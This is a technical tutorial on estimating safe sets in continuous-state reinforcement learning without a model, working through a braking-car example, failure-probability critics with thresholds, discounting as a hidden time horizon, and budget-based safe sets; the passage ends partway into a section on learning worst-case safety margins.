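# Model-free estimation of safe sets in continuous-state reinforcement learning

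## What a safe set is and what an agent without a model can know of it

A safe set is a set of states from which a system can avoid failure forever. The idea comes from control engineering, where a state can look harmless even though failure is already unavoidable. For example, a drone ten metres from a building may be unable to turn away in time. Engineers who know a machine's equations of motion can calculate its safe set, at least when few variables describe the machine. A reinforcement learning agent often lacks these equations, so it must estimate the set from its own experience, in which states vary continuously and rarely repeat.

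In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to act by trying things out. At each step it is in a *state*, the list of numbers that describes its situation, and picks an *action*, such as how hard to brake. The action leads to the next state and a *reward*, a number that scores the step. A *policy* is the agent's rule for picking an action in each state.

The *value function* of a policy gives the total reward to expect from each state if the agent follows that policy from there on. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, gives rewards less weight the further in the future they are. With γ = 0.99, a reward 20 steps away counts for 0.82 of the same reward now, and one 100 steps away for 0.37. Agents rarely have the exact value function, so they train an approximation, usually a neural network, called the *critic*. A *safety critic* scores a state, or a state and an action together, by the danger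 that lies ahead. Some estimate the probability of a failure, others the smallest margin still to come. In *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2023) regard learning this critic as the key issue for methods that check each action before the agent takes it.

### Doomed states and the largest safe set

Take a car driving straight at a wall, with brakes that slow it by at most 5 m/s². Two numbers make up its state, the distance $d$ to the wall and the speed $v$. The *failure set* holds the states that count as failures in themselves: here, the car has reached the wall and is still moving. Stopping from speed $v$ takes $v^2/(2 \times 5)$ metres, so the car can avoid the wall exactly when

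$$v^2 \le 10\,d.$$

At 20 m/s the car needs 40 m to stop. Suppose it has only 30 m. It has not hit the wall yet, so a contact sensor would detect nothing, but it is going to crash. Even under full braking, it hits the wall after 2 seconds, or 20 steps of 0.1 s, still moving at 10 m/s. The car is in a *doomed state*, one that has not failed but from which every course of action ends in failure.

The *largest safe set* is what remains after removing the failure set and the doomed states. It contains every state from which at least one course of action avoids failure forever. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) defines it this way and also calls it the viability kernel, a term from viability theory. This branch of mathematics dates from 1976 and studies how systems in biology, economics and engineering can evolve without breaking their constraints. It also defines a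 stricter set, the invariance kernel, which contains the states from which *nothing* the system does leads to failure. For a car with a working accelerator and a wall in front of it, the invariance kernel is empty because the car can always be driven into the wall. An agent in the largest safe set can likewise still fail if it takes the wrong actions.

A *policy's safe set* holds the states from which that policy avoids failure. A single policy will often fail from states where another would not. A driver who never brakes harder than 2.5 m/s² needs 80 m to stop from 20 m/s, so the state at 60 m and 20 m/s lies in the largest safe set but outside this driver's own. Another driver, who brakes fully but only once the wall is 35 m away, crashes at 20 m/s even from a start at 100 m.

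Every policy's safe set lies inside the largest safe set, because if a policy avoids failure from some state, then failure is avoidable from that state. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, prove the same containment in a more general setting, where the constraints used in training may differ from the real ones. They also note that a policy's safe set typically starts small and grows during training. In their emergency-braking task, a policy trained for 50 steps drove into states it could not recover from, while a policy trained for 10,000 steps avoided them. An agent that judges danger by its own partly trained policy will therefore classify some states as unsafe even though a better policy could avoid failure from them.

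*Policy Library CBF* (2026) shows how much the choice of policy matters by comparing three fixed emergency manoeuvres for a point moving in a plane at 2 m/s with accelerations of at most 0.5 m/s². One manoeuvre stops the point, and the other two swerve, one to each side. Each manoeuvre's safe set covers only part of the viability kernel, and replacing one manoeuvre with another adds some states and removes others. The proposed method simulates several manoeuvres and takes the union of their safe sets. The union over all possible policies would be the largest safe set.

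### Staying in the set one step at a time

A set is *control invariant* if, from every state in it, some action keeps the agent in the set. If the set also contains no failure states, the agent can avoid failure for ever by always choosing such an action. It only has to look one step ahead, because the next state will also have an action that keeps it in the set. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), a tutorial on systems that override unsafe controllers, defines the viability kernel as the largest control-invariant subset of the allowed states.

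For the car, the set $v^2 \le 10d$ is control invariant because full braking keeps the car in it. The smaller set $v^2 \le 5d$ is also control invariant, since braking at 2.5 m/s² is enough to stay in it. The set of parked states is control invariant too, but it allows no driving. A collection of safe states need not be control invariant. For example, every state at 20 m/s between 50 m and 60 m from the wall is safe, but a car at 50 m leaves that collection whatever it does next. An estimate can therefore contain only safe states and still be unreliable for choosing actions, because in some of those states no action keeps the agent inside it.

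On the boundary, safety depends on the next action. A car 40 m from the wall at 20 m/s is safe if it brakes fully now. If it coasts for one step of 0.1 s, it will be 38 m from the wall, still at 20 m/s, and unable to stop in time. This is why many safety critics score a state and an action together. Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021), in *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints*, build their theory on such pairs. A pair is viable if it leads into the viability kernel, and a policy stays safe if it picks only viable pairs.

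The definitions so far assume that the same action in the same state always has the same result. Wind or other drivers can change that result. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) takes the cautious approach and requires a course of action that works against every disturbance within stated limits. Learning methods more often require only that the probability of failure be low.

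### Computing the set when the equations are known

When the system's equations are known, the standard tool is Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, named after the partial differential equation that describes the problem in continuous time. It starts from a *safety margin* $g(s)$, a number that is positive when the state $s$ has not failed and negative when it has. For the car, the margin is the distance to the wall. For each state, the method then computes how large the agent can keep its smallest future margin by choosing its actions. The states where this value is zero or more make up the largest safe set.

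Dynamic programming finds the value by working backwards from failure. The computer lays a grid over the states, fills each point with its margin, and then passes over the grid again and again. If $f(s,a)$ is the next state after action $a$, each pass applies

$$V_{k+1}(s) = \min\Big\{\, g(s),\ \max_a V_k\big(f(s,a)\big) \Big\}, \qquad V_0(s) = g(s).$$

The new entry is the smaller of the margin at the point and the best entry the agent can reach in one step.

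For example, the entry for 30 m and 20 m/s starts at 30. With steps of 0.1 s, and ignoring rounding between grid points, it falls to 28.0 after one pass, to 12.5 after ten and to 0 after twenty. The next pass makes it negative, and after forty passes it settles at −10. The calculation lets the car continue through the wall, so −10 means that it would stop 10 m too late. Each pass carries information about the crash back by one time step, so a calculation that ended after ten passes would still count this state as safe, although the crash is unavoidable. Yang and colleagues show the same effect with a planner that looks only five steps ahead in their braking task. By the time the obstacle comes within those five steps, full braking no longer helps.

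Derajić works through the braking example for a robot and gives the final value in closed form. For the car it is $V(d,v) = d - v^2/10$. The gap between the margin and the value is the braking distance, which is 40 m at 20 m/s wherever the wall is.

The size of the grid keeps engineers from doing this everywhere. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) gives figures for a grid with 101 points per variable: two variables need 10,201 points, four need more than 10⁸, and six need more than 10¹², which takes several terabytes to store. A robot arm with six joints has twelve variables, a position and a speed for each joint, and would need about 10²⁴ points at that resolution. Derajić puts the practical limit at roughly five or six variables. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, likewise found no practical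 use of grid methods beyond six.

Faster hardware has cut computing time considerably but has barely raised the number of variables a solver can handle. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, November 2026) presents a solver that handles a standard three-variable pursuit problem in 9 milliseconds on one workstation graphics card. That is fast enough to recompute the set while the robot moves, which matters because a stored solution is valid only for the obstacles and dynamics it assumed. A four-variable problem took 16 milliseconds on a coarse grid of 31 points per variable and 220 milliseconds at 51 points per variable. Weekly and Bayen state that computation still grows exponentially with the number of variables, and they recommend other tools above four variables.

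One of those tools replaces the grid with a neural network. *Contract2Reach* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trains such networks for a quadrotor with 13 state variables and for a 40-variable test system. The method still uses the known dynamics to generate training targets. It loses the exhaustive coverage of a grid because samples are sparse in so many dimensions, and the paper warns that approximation errors can label unsafe states as safe. Agents without a model have the same problem, but more severely.

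### What is lost without the equations

To find the best action at each grid point, the update above needs $f(s,a)$ for every action there, which a model supplies. An agent without a model has only a record of *transitions*, each consisting of a state, the action it took there, the signal it received and the state that followed. It has tried one action from that exact state and will probably never be there again. It has to generalise from nearby cases to conclude anything about the other actions, or about a state half a metre further on. A neural network does this by fitting a smooth function, and a small error in the fit misclassifies states near the edge of the safe set.

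A crash in the record also does not prove that the starting state was doomed. Suppose a car starts 60 m from the wall at 20 m/s, coasts, and crashes. Full braking would have stopped it after 40 m. To prove doom, the agent would have to rule out every course of action. Safety is easier to show, at least where the same action always has the same result. If the car comes to rest short of the wall and can stay there, every state it passed through on the way was safe. But a trajectory that has not failed yet shows little. The car at 30 m goes 19 steps without failing, even though it cannot avoid the crash.

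The agent usually learns where failure lies by failing. Massiani and colleagues tested exploration on a simulated toy hovering craft with one state variable and one action. Their learner started from a cautious estimate and ran 20 episodes of at most 10 steps. It collected 196 samples and failed four times, the last time in episode 15. At the end, its policy was safe in nearly the whole viability kernel, although its estimate of the set of viable state-action pairs was still 43% too small. When the learner proposed actions at random instead, and so tested the boundary everywhere, the estimate was 9% too small after 197 samples. Four failures matter little in a toy simulation but are serious for a physical car, and real problems have many more variables.

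In exchange, the agent does not need a grid, so it can work with far more state variables than a grid could handle. Ganai and colleagues list model-free methods with published results on systems of 17 and 18 state variables, and on one lidar-based state of 112. However, Yang and colleagues note that learned versions of reachability often lack formal guarantees, and that methods that verify the network to restore them tend to run into the scaling problem again.

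### What "model-free" means

Authors use *model-free* in more than one sense, and the value of a result depends on which sense they mean. From here on, the term has its strict sense of learning only from experienced transitions, without known or learned equations that predict the next state. Training in a simulator still counts as model-free if the agent can only run the simulator forward, as it would have to proceed in the real world.

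*Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Local Planning* (2023) distinguishes three kinds of access. Under *online access*, the agent starts from an initial state and reaches other states only by acting. Most reinforcement learning algorithms work this way. *Local access* also lets the agent return to any state it has already visited, which is possible in a simulator that can save its state. Under *random access*, the agent can choose any state and action and receive a sample of what follows. Theorists also call this a generative model, and *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists as one of its advantages that it separates learning from the need to explore.

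Random access is very useful for estimating safe sets because an engineer can place the simulated car at 30 m and 20 m/s, try every braking force, and repeat this wherever the boundary is in doubt. The simulator evaluates $f(s,a)$ without revealing the equations. An agent with online access must drive to the 30 m state to learn anything about it, and then it crashes. Local access falls between the two, since after a crash the agent can go back to 40 m and brake instead of coasting to find out whether the crash was avoidable from there.

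*Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes its method as model-free and reports zero safety violations on a standard set of simulated tasks. The method queries a black-box dynamics function, such as a digital twin (a detailed simulator of the real system), and the survey by Zhao and colleagues lists black-box dynamics among the method's assumptions. An earlier paper, *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), objects to using a digital twin because that still relies on a dynamics model. It claims to use no explicit or implicit dynamics model, so of the two papers, only this one uses "model-free" in the strict sense.

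Some methods combine model-free learning with a known model. *C-STEP* (Daubt and Redder, 2026) trains the policy with a standard model-free algorithm, but computes the reward by sampling trajectories through the robot's known dynamics to estimate how much space the robot can still reach without a collision. In simulated drone flights on 100 maps, the safest version reached the goal 99% of the time, against 82% with the ordinary reward. Because the reward depends on a model, this result is weak evidence about what a learner could do without one.

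### What the agent is told, and how the estimate can be wrong

A model-free agent can learn about failure from three kinds of signal. A *failure flag* is a single bit that records whether the agent has failed. A *cost* is a non-negative number given to the agent when it violates a constraint, and it can grow with the severity of the violation. A *signed safety margin* is the most informative because it varies before anything has gone wrong, but someone has to define it and a sensor has to measure it. Distance to a wall is an easy margin to define and measure, but it is much less obvious what number should represent how far a robot hand is from dropping a glass.

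For the car at 20 m/s, and then at the moment of impact, the signals look like this:

| State | Flag | Cost | Margin | True status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m, 20 m/s | 0 | 0 | 50 m | safe, with 10 m to spare |
| 40 m, 20 m/s | 0 | 0 | 40 m | safe only under full braking |
| 30 m, 20 m/s | 0 | 0 | 30 m | doomed |
| at the wall, 10 m/s | 1 | 1 | 0 m, then negative | failed |

Nothing in the first three rows distinguishes the doomed state. The margin shrinks smoothly from 50 to 30 and stays positive across the boundary of the safe set. Whichever signal the agent receives, it has to propagate information about the crash back over 20 steps, as the grid calculation does, but with sampled transitions in place of $f(s,a)$.

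The estimate can be wrong in two ways. A *false-safe error* is an unsafe state that the estimate includes in the safe set. Suppose the agent overestimates its brakes and uses the rule $v^2 \le 15d$. At 30 m and 20 m/s this gives 400 ≤ 450, so the rule classifies the state as safe even though the car needs 40 m to stop. A *false-unsafe error* is a safe state that the estimate leaves out. The rule $v^2 \le 5d$ makes this error at 60 m and 20 m/s, where the car could stop with 20 m to spare. An estimate with many false-unsafe errors is *conservative*. False-safe errors can lead to a crash, while false-unsafe errors can make the car drive very slowly or not at all, so a single accuracy figure that combines them is not very informative.

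Whether a state is misclassified also depends on which set the estimate is meant to match. For the driver who brakes at 2.5 m/s², leaving out the state at 60 m and 20 m/s is correct, because that driver will crash from there. Leaving it out is a false-unsafe error if the estimate is meant to match the largest safe set.

Massiani, Heim and Trimpe prove that an estimate used to correct one policy can contain unsafe state-action pairs without harm, provided the corrected policy would never choose them. The estimate only has to exclude unsafe pairs whose action is at least as close to the policy's preferred action as the nearest safe action is. For example, a car whose policy always brakes early is not harmed by a critic that is wrong about what happens at 30 m and 20 m/s, but the same error can cause a crash if the policy drives faster.

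## Estimating the probability of failure and setting a threshold

The simplest score for a safety critic to learn is the probability of failure, which requires only a failure flag. The safe set is then every state that scores at or below a chosen threshold. Geibel and Wysotzki (2005) give the basic form of this approach in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*. The threshold sets how much risk is acceptable. If the critic discounts the future, the threshold also limits how far ahead a failure can be and still count.

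### Risk as an expected cost

Geibel and Wysotzki define the *risk* of a state under a policy π as the probability that the agent, following π from there, ever enters the failure set $F$:

$$\rho^\pi(s) = P\big(s_t \in F \text{ for some } t \mid s_0 = s\big).$$

To make the risk learnable, they give the agent a cost of 1 for a failure and 0 for everything else, and they end the episode when it fails. The total cost of an episode is then 1 if the agent fails and 0 otherwise, so the expected total cost equals the probability of failure, which is the risk. This holds only with a discount factor of 1, so that a late failure counts as much as an early one.

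The agent estimates the expectation by *temporal-difference learning*, which moves the estimate for one step towards the estimate for the next. Suppose the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and arrives in $s'$. It then sets

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,y,$$

where the target $y$ is 1 if $s'$ is a failure and $Q(s',a')$ otherwise. Here $a'$ is the action the policy would take in $s'$, and α is a step size between 0 and 1. The observed next state takes the place of $f(s,a)$. If all estimates start at 0 and α is 0.5, the first crash raises only the last state-action pair before the wall, to 0.5. If the car repeats the same approach and crashes again, the pair before that one rises to 0.25. Knowledge of the crash travels backwards one step per crash.

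The user picks a threshold ω, and the agent looks for the policy with the most reward whose risk is at most ω. Geibel and Wysotzki do this by maximising $\xi V - \rho$, where $V$ is the ordinary value, $\rho$ is the risk and $\xi$ is a weight. They start at ξ = 0, which gives the lowest-risk policy, and raise ξ until the risk at a state of interest exceeds ω.

They first tried this on a grid of 36 cells, 11 of which were failures, where 21% of moves go in a wrong direction. With ω = 0.13, the least risky policy kept all 25 remaining cells below the threshold, but the policy with the highest reward put two of them above it. The same threshold can therefore give different safe sets under different policies. The algorithm stopped at ξ = 0.64 with a policy that kept all 25 cells below the threshold.

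Their main experiment has continuous states. A tank feeds a distillation column, and the agent sets the outflow at each of 16 time steps. The outflow should stay near 0.8, but the inflow is random, and the run fails if the tank level leaves the range from 0.25 to 0.75. Geibel and Wysotzki compared the learned controller with an earlier optimisation method that used the tank's equations. The figures are squared deviations from the ideal outflow, so lower is better:

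| Controller | 20% risk allowed | 10% risk allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier method, with equations | 0.0123 | 0.0484 |
| Learned, observes the tank level | 0.0076 | 0.0200 |
| Learned, does not observe the level | 0.0104 | 0.0622 |

The earlier method fixes all 16 outflows in advance, so the last row is the fairer comparison. In that row, the learner did slightly better at the loose threshold and worse at the strict one. Its clear advantage in the middle row depends on feedback from the tank.

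A harder version also limited the concentrations of two substances in the tank. The learner's lowest risk was 0.062, so it would have found no acceptable policy for a user who set the threshold at 0.05. Geibel and Wysotzki expect that the agent could do better if its state included more measurements, such as the inflow rates. The risk of a state thus depends on what the agent can observe as well as on its policy.

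### How discounting turns a threshold into a time limit

A tank run ends after 16 steps, so a discount factor of 1 works. Many tasks have no fixed end, and there the undiscounted update can fail to correct a wrong estimate. For example, a parked car's next state is the same as its current one, so if the critic's initial estimate is 0.5, the target is also 0.5 and the estimate never changes. With a discount factor γ below 1, the target is 0.5γ, and repeated updates shrink the estimate to 0. Geibel and Wysotzki consider a discounted risk for a related reason, to stop their algorithm from oscillating between policies, but they warn that it underestimates the actual risk.

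The discounted critic works like this. A failed state has the value 1 and ends the episode. One step before a certain failure the target is γ, two steps before it is γ², and $T$ steps before it is $\gamma^T$. If the agent never fails, the value is 0. When $T$ is random, the critic learns the average,

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{T}\big],$$

with $\gamma^T$ counted as 0 when no failure ever comes.

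Now suppose that the system is deterministic and that a state counts as safe when its value is at most ε. A state from which the agent is certain to fail in $T$ steps then counts as safe whenever $\gamma^T \le \varepsilon$, or equivalently

$$T \ge \frac{\ln \varepsilon}{\ln \gamma}.$$

The threshold is a hidden time horizon. Nothing in this case is uncertain, so ε cannot express a tolerance for risk. It only determines how distant a certain failure must be before the critic ignores it. The table gives the smallest such number of steps:

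| | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.7 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| γ = 0.9 | 16 | 22 | 29 |
| γ = 0.99 | 161 | 230 | 299 |
| γ = 0.999 | 1,609 | 2,302 | 2,995 |

The horizon depends far more on the discount factor γ than on the threshold ε. Halving ε from 0.1 to 0.05 at γ = 0.99 adds 69 steps, while raising γ to 0.999 multiplies the horizon by ten.

The car that starts 30 m from the wall at 20 m/s crashes after 20 steps even under full braking. With γ = 0.99 its value is 0.818, well above any sensible threshold. With γ = 0.9 its value is 0.122, so a threshold of ε = 0.2 classifies it as safe. At 20 m/s the car needs 40 m to stop, but with the same γ and ε, every distance between about 24.4 m and 40 m is wrongly classified as safe. Even a perfectly trained critic would make these false-safe errors, because they come from the definition of the score, not from a lack of data.

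In a deterministic system, the threshold ε can be set using $N$, the largest number of steps that can pass between entering a doomed state and failing under the policy that the critic evaluates. Every doomed state scores at least $\gamma^N$ and every safe state scores 0, so any ε between the two separates them. For the car at 20 m/s under full braking, $N$ is 40. With γ = 0.99, doomed states score at least 0.669, which leaves a wide range for ε, but with γ = 0.9 they score as little as 0.015, and an error of that size in the network's output is enough to confuse safe and doomed states.

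The horizon is also measured in steps, not seconds. If the car's controller runs ten times as fast, with steps of 0.01 s, the crash is 200 steps away and the state's value at γ = 0.99 falls from 0.818 to 0.134. A threshold of 0.2 now classifies the state as safe, although the car and the wall have not changed. Keeping the same horizon in seconds would require γ = 0.999.

Slow failures are harder to detect. A drone with five minutes of battery left may be too far from its charger to return. At ten steps per second it will fail in 3,000 steps, and with γ = 0.99 its value is below $10^{-13}$, which no neural network can reliably distinguish from 0.

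### One number for likelihood and delay

When outcomes are random, the discounted score mixes how likely a failure is with how soon it would come. With γ = 0.99, all of the following score about 0.10:

- a 10% chance of crashing at the next step, and otherwise no crash at all
- a 50% chance of crashing 160 steps from now
- a certain crash 229 steps from now

An operator would want to treat these cases very differently, but cannot tell from the score alone which one applies. The last is a doomed state if no other policy does better, while the first may be a safe state with a small risk that the agent could remove by choosing another action.

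Small risks that never stop are easy to miss. Suppose that a policy has a 0.1% chance of failing at every step. It will fail eventually with probability 1, and it fails within 1,000 steps with probability 63%. Its discounted score is

$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.99}{1 - 0.99 \times 0.999} \approx 0.09,$$

which is below a threshold of 0.1.

Geibel and Wysotzki mention that the discounted score can be read as a true probability if we suppose that at each step the task ends for some unrelated reason with probability 1 − γ. The score is then the probability that the agent fails before the task ends. With γ = 0.99, this imagined task lasts 100 steps on average. The score is a reasonable measure of risk if the real task lasts about that long, but not if the robot is meant to run all day.

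### Filtering actions with the score

*Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) combines deep reinforcement learning with a discounted failure critic and uses this safety critic to block individual actions. The method, SQRL, has two phases. During *pre-training*, the agent learns a policy and the critic together on an easier task, in a setting where failures do little harm, such as a simulator. During *fine-tuning*, it learns a harder task while the critic restricts its actions.

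The restriction is called *action masking*. At each step the agent samples several actions from its policy, discards those that score above ε, and picks one of the rest according to how likely the policy was to choose it. If none remain, it takes the action with the lowest score. Training also penalizes the agent for proposing actions that score above ε, so it should need the mask less over time.

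Much of the design determines which policy's failures the critic learns to predict. Early in training the policy is nearly random, so even a careful action often leads to a crash because of what the agent does next. A critic trained on all of that experience would score almost every action as dangerous. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore train it mainly on recent episodes in which the mask was active. In pre-training they also favour actions that score just under the threshold, since those are the most informative about where the boundary lies. They depart from the theory by sampling the next action in the training target from the policy without the mask, because with the early critic, the mask would exclude most safe actions.

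The paper proves that a masked policy has a discounted failure probability of at most ε. The proof relies on four assumptions, which Srinivasan and colleagues say they do not impose in the experiments:

- The critic is exact for every state-action pair the agent has experienced.
- Any transition into failure has either zero probability or a probability above ε.
- The pre-training data cover every state and action that comes up in fine-tuning.
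- In every state that has not failed, some action has a positive probability of leading to another state that has not failed.

The coverage assumption is hard to meet when the new task differs from the old one, as when a robot has to run faster than it ever has. The last assumption is a bigger problem for estimating a safe set. In a deterministic system, it means that the agent can always move from one unfailed state to another, and so can avoid failure forever from any of them, which rules out doomed states. The car violates this assumption in the last step before the wall, when no amount of braking helps. The guarantee also bounds the discounted probability, so it has the same hidden horizon.

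That horizon was short. With the default settings in the paper's appendix, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.7, a state counts as safe even if failure is certain to occur seven or more steps later. A state with a 14% chance of failure at the next step also counts as safe, since 0.14 × 0.7 is just under 0.1. In the navigation task γ was 0.65, which shortens the horizon to six steps. Episodes lasted 30 steps in that task, 100 in a robot-hand task and 500 in a walking-robot task. With these settings the critic filters out imminent failures but gives little information about which states make failure unavoidable.

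The safety critic was still useful in three simulated tasks, where Srinivasan and colleagues compared SQRL with the same learning algorithm without a safety critic, among other baselines. In the first, an agent had to reach a goal beyond two lava pits while noise disturbed its movements. With SQRL, it fell in during only 1% of fine-tuning episodes. In the second, a four-legged robot that could already walk at 0.3 m/s had to learn to walk at 0.4 m/s. It fell about 5% of the time while learning, and about three times as often without the safety critic. In the third, a five-fingered hand had to rotate a cube. SQRL dropped the cube less than any other method, but the algorithm without a safety critic learned to rotate it better. A short horizon can be enough where a bad action leads to a fall within a few steps. It would not be enough for the car, because a crash 20 steps away scores only 0.0008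 with γ = 0.7.

Srinivasan and colleagues also varied the threshold in the navigation task. With ε = 0.05 the agent took the long way around the pits, and with ε = 0.2 it crossed the narrow bridge between them. They present this as a way to choose how much risk to accept, which is partly right, but if the experiment used the listed γ of 0.65, raising ε also shortened the horizon from seven steps to four. The agent may therefore have crossed the bridge because it accepted more risk, because it looked less far ahead, or both.

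### The case for a threshold of zero

A threshold of exactly zero avoids these problems. $\gamma^T$ is positive however late a failure comes, so a score of exactly 0 means that the probability of ever failing is 0, for any discount factor $\gamma > 0$.

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, argue for zero on broader grounds. Their threshold applies to a policy's expected total cost over an episode, which is more common in safe reinforcement learning than a threshold on single states. Papers that use Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated tasks, often allow a total cost of 25. Wagner and colleagues object that no amount of catastrophic failure is acceptable, and that using a positive limit confuses the problem statement with a setting that helps the algorithm learn. The setting also does not transfer between tasks, since they estimate that learning needs a limit of about 17 on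 the hardest navigation tasks but well below 1 on some others.

Existing algorithms work poorly with a cost limit of zero. Many add a penalty for cost and adjust its weight, raising it when the cost is above the limit and lowering it when the cost is below. Cost can't fall below a limit of zero, so the weight never decreases. Another standard method is constrained policy optimisation (CPO). Whenever the policy exceeds the limit, CPO stops pursuing reward and reduces cost as fast as it can. In a small example from Wagner and colleagues, the agent can enter a state where one action earns the reward and another incurs the cost. CPO makes the agent less likely to enter that state and never reverses this, although the better solution is to enter and choose the action that earns the reward.

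SB-TRPO sets a weaker requirement for each update. It first calculates how far one small policy change could lower the cost, then requires only a fraction β of that reduction and uses the remaining freedom to increase reward. If the current cost is 10 and one update could lower it to 6, β = 0.75 requires a cost of at most 7. Wagner and colleagues prove that with β below 1 the idealised method converges to the lowest achievable cost and the highest reward available at that cost. The proof assumes finitely many states and exact updates, so it does not cover the continuous tasks in their experiments.

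They trained on seven Safety Gymnasium tasks with up to 88 state variables, for 20 million steps each, and compared ten other methods with the limit set to zero. They also reran some of those methods with a limit of 15. Each entry below gives the share of episodes without any violation, followed by the average reward when episodes with a violation count as 0:

| Task | SB-TRPO | CPO, limit 0 | CPO, limit 15 |
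|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 99%, 7.5 | 99%, 0.96 | 54%, 8.3 |
| Point Push | 79%, 0.33 | 77%, −1.2 | 61%, 0.24 |
| Point Goal | 68%, 1.6 | 86%, −1.3 | 69%, 0.29 |
| Swimmer Velocity | 98%, 48 | 99%, −3.8 | 0.1%, 0.001 |

The results support the complaint that the same limit has different effects in different tasks. A limit of 15 allowed a violation in nearly every Swimmer episode, but on Point Goal it left CPO about as safe as SB-TRPO. Rescaling costs is one response. The results give less support to the paper's claim that a positive limit makes the other methods less safe on the easier tasks without improving reward much. On Car Circle, CPO's reward rose from 0.96 to 8.3 even though almost half of its episodes counted as 0.

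SB-TRPO also did not eliminate violations, although it aims to. It violated a constraint in about a third of episodes on Point Goal, and no method came close to perfect safety on the harder tasks. Wagner and colleagues attribute this partly to sparse costs, since the agent receives no signal for a near miss, and they recommend additional safeguards in deployment. The method does not estimate which states are safe, and its main version trains no critic. They note that policies on Car Circle that had almost stopped violating the constraint sometimes started again, because the update does not measure how close the agent is to the boundary.

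### Safe sets that depend on a budget

In some tasks no policy can reach zero. Geibel and Wysotzki's tank has random inflows with no strict upper limit, so every controller has some chance of failing, and the set of states with zero risk is empty. Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, replace the single safe set with a family of sets, one for each amount of cost that the agent may still incur. Let $V_C^*(s)$ be the lowest expected discounted cost that any policy can achieve from $s$. For a budget $b$, the safe set is

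$$S(b) = \{\, s : V_C^*(s) \le b \,\}.$$

An action is allowed if the lowest expected cost after taking it, $Q_C^*(s,a)$, is also at most $b$. When a failure costs 1 and everything else costs 0, $S(0)$ is the largest safe set, and larger budgets add riskier states.

The remaining budget becomes part of the agent's state. In a deterministic system, the agent subtracts each cost $c$ as it occurs and divides by γ:

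$$b' = \frac{b - c}{\gamma}.$$

The division by γ is necessary because the original limit applies to discounted costs, and it shows how discounting limits the horizon. If an agent starts with a budget of 0.1 and γ = 0.99 and incurs no cost, its budget grows by about 1% per step. After 230 steps the budget exceeds 1, which is enough to permit a failure. The doomed car also belongs to $S(0.2)$ when γ = 0.9. The calculation is correct for a discounted budget, but such a budget describes crashes poorly.

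This rule breaks down when outcomes are random. Ignore discounting for a moment and suppose that an agent with a budget of 0.1 takes an action that leads, with equal chances, to a state where the lowest expected cost is 0 or to one where it is 0.2. The average is 0.1, so the action is allowed. In the unlucky case the agent still has a budget of 0.1, and no action fits within it. Brahmanage and Kumar therefore use a different update,

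$$b' = V_C^*(s') + \frac{b - Q_C^*(s,a)}{\gamma},$$

which gives the agent 0.2 in the unlucky case and 0 in the lucky one. They prove that the agent then always has an allowed action and that its expected cost stays within the original budget, provided that the budget is achievable and the cost values are exact. The guarantee covers the average over many runs. In a single run, bad luck increases the budget, so the rule never forbids the least dangerous action, however dangerous that action is.

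The method learns from a fixed set of recorded transitions and never acts during training, so it is strictly model-free. It first learns the cost values while ignoring reward, then learns a policy from the same records with budgets added to the states. On a small grid world with a known exact optimum, it stayed within the budget and earned only slightly less reward than the optimum, and the gap shrank as the randomness decreased. Its average cost was below the limit on all 38 standard tasks, which none of the four main competing methods achieved. However, on one task, with costs scaled so that the limit is 1, the average was 0.79 with a standard deviation of 2.10, so some runs went far over the limit.

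Brahmanage and Kumar also used about two years of ship movements in the Singapore Strait, with a cost of 1 whenever the ship came within 555 m of another vessel. In the busiest fifth of the scenarios, the human captains had such an encounter 30% of the time. The learned policy reduced this to 26% and reached its destination in 88% of runs. One competing method had encounters in 11% of runs but never reached the destination.

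Wagner and colleagues accept positive limits for costs such as wear or battery use, so the two papers disagree only about accidents and near misses that no known policy eliminates. The captains' record suggests that a limit of zero on close encounters would keep ships out of the strait at busy times. Collisions should be counted separately, because a single budget would let the agent trade them against close encounters. Brahmanage and Kumar's framework allows a separate budget for each kind of cost, so an operator could set the collision budget to zero and still allow some close encounters. Even then, the collision critic needs a small positive threshold, because a neural network rarely outputs exactly 0 for a safe state. That threshold has to be larger than the network's error on safe states and smaller than $\gamma^N$, the lowest score of a state in which a collision is already certain.

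## Estimating the worst safety margin still to come

If the agent receives a signed safety margin instead of a failure flag, its critic can estimate how close the agent will come to failure. The quantity to learn is the smallest margin that the agent will ever meet if it acts as well as possible:

$$V(s) = \max_{\pi}\ \min_{t \ge 0}\ g(s_t), \qquad s_0 = s.$$

Hamilton-Jacobi methods compute this *safety value* on a grid. For the car, it is $d - v^2/10$. The largest safe set consists of the states where the value is zero or more, so in principle nobody has to choose a threshold. In practice, the standard way of learning the value moves the boundary so that the set includes some unsafe states.

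### An equation with too many solutions

Write $s'$ for the state that follows action $a$. The values on which the grid calculation settles satisfy

$$V(s) = \min\Big\{\, g(s),\ \max_a V(s') \Big\}.$$

The grid calculation starts from $V = g$, but a learner starts from whatever its untrained network outputs. If that estimate is too low, the equation does not correct it. For a car parked 10 m from the wall that can do no better than stay there, the equation becomes $V = \min\{10, V\}$. The correct value of 10 satisfies it, but so does −5. Any constant below the lowest possible margin solves the equation for all states at once and classifies every state as doomed.

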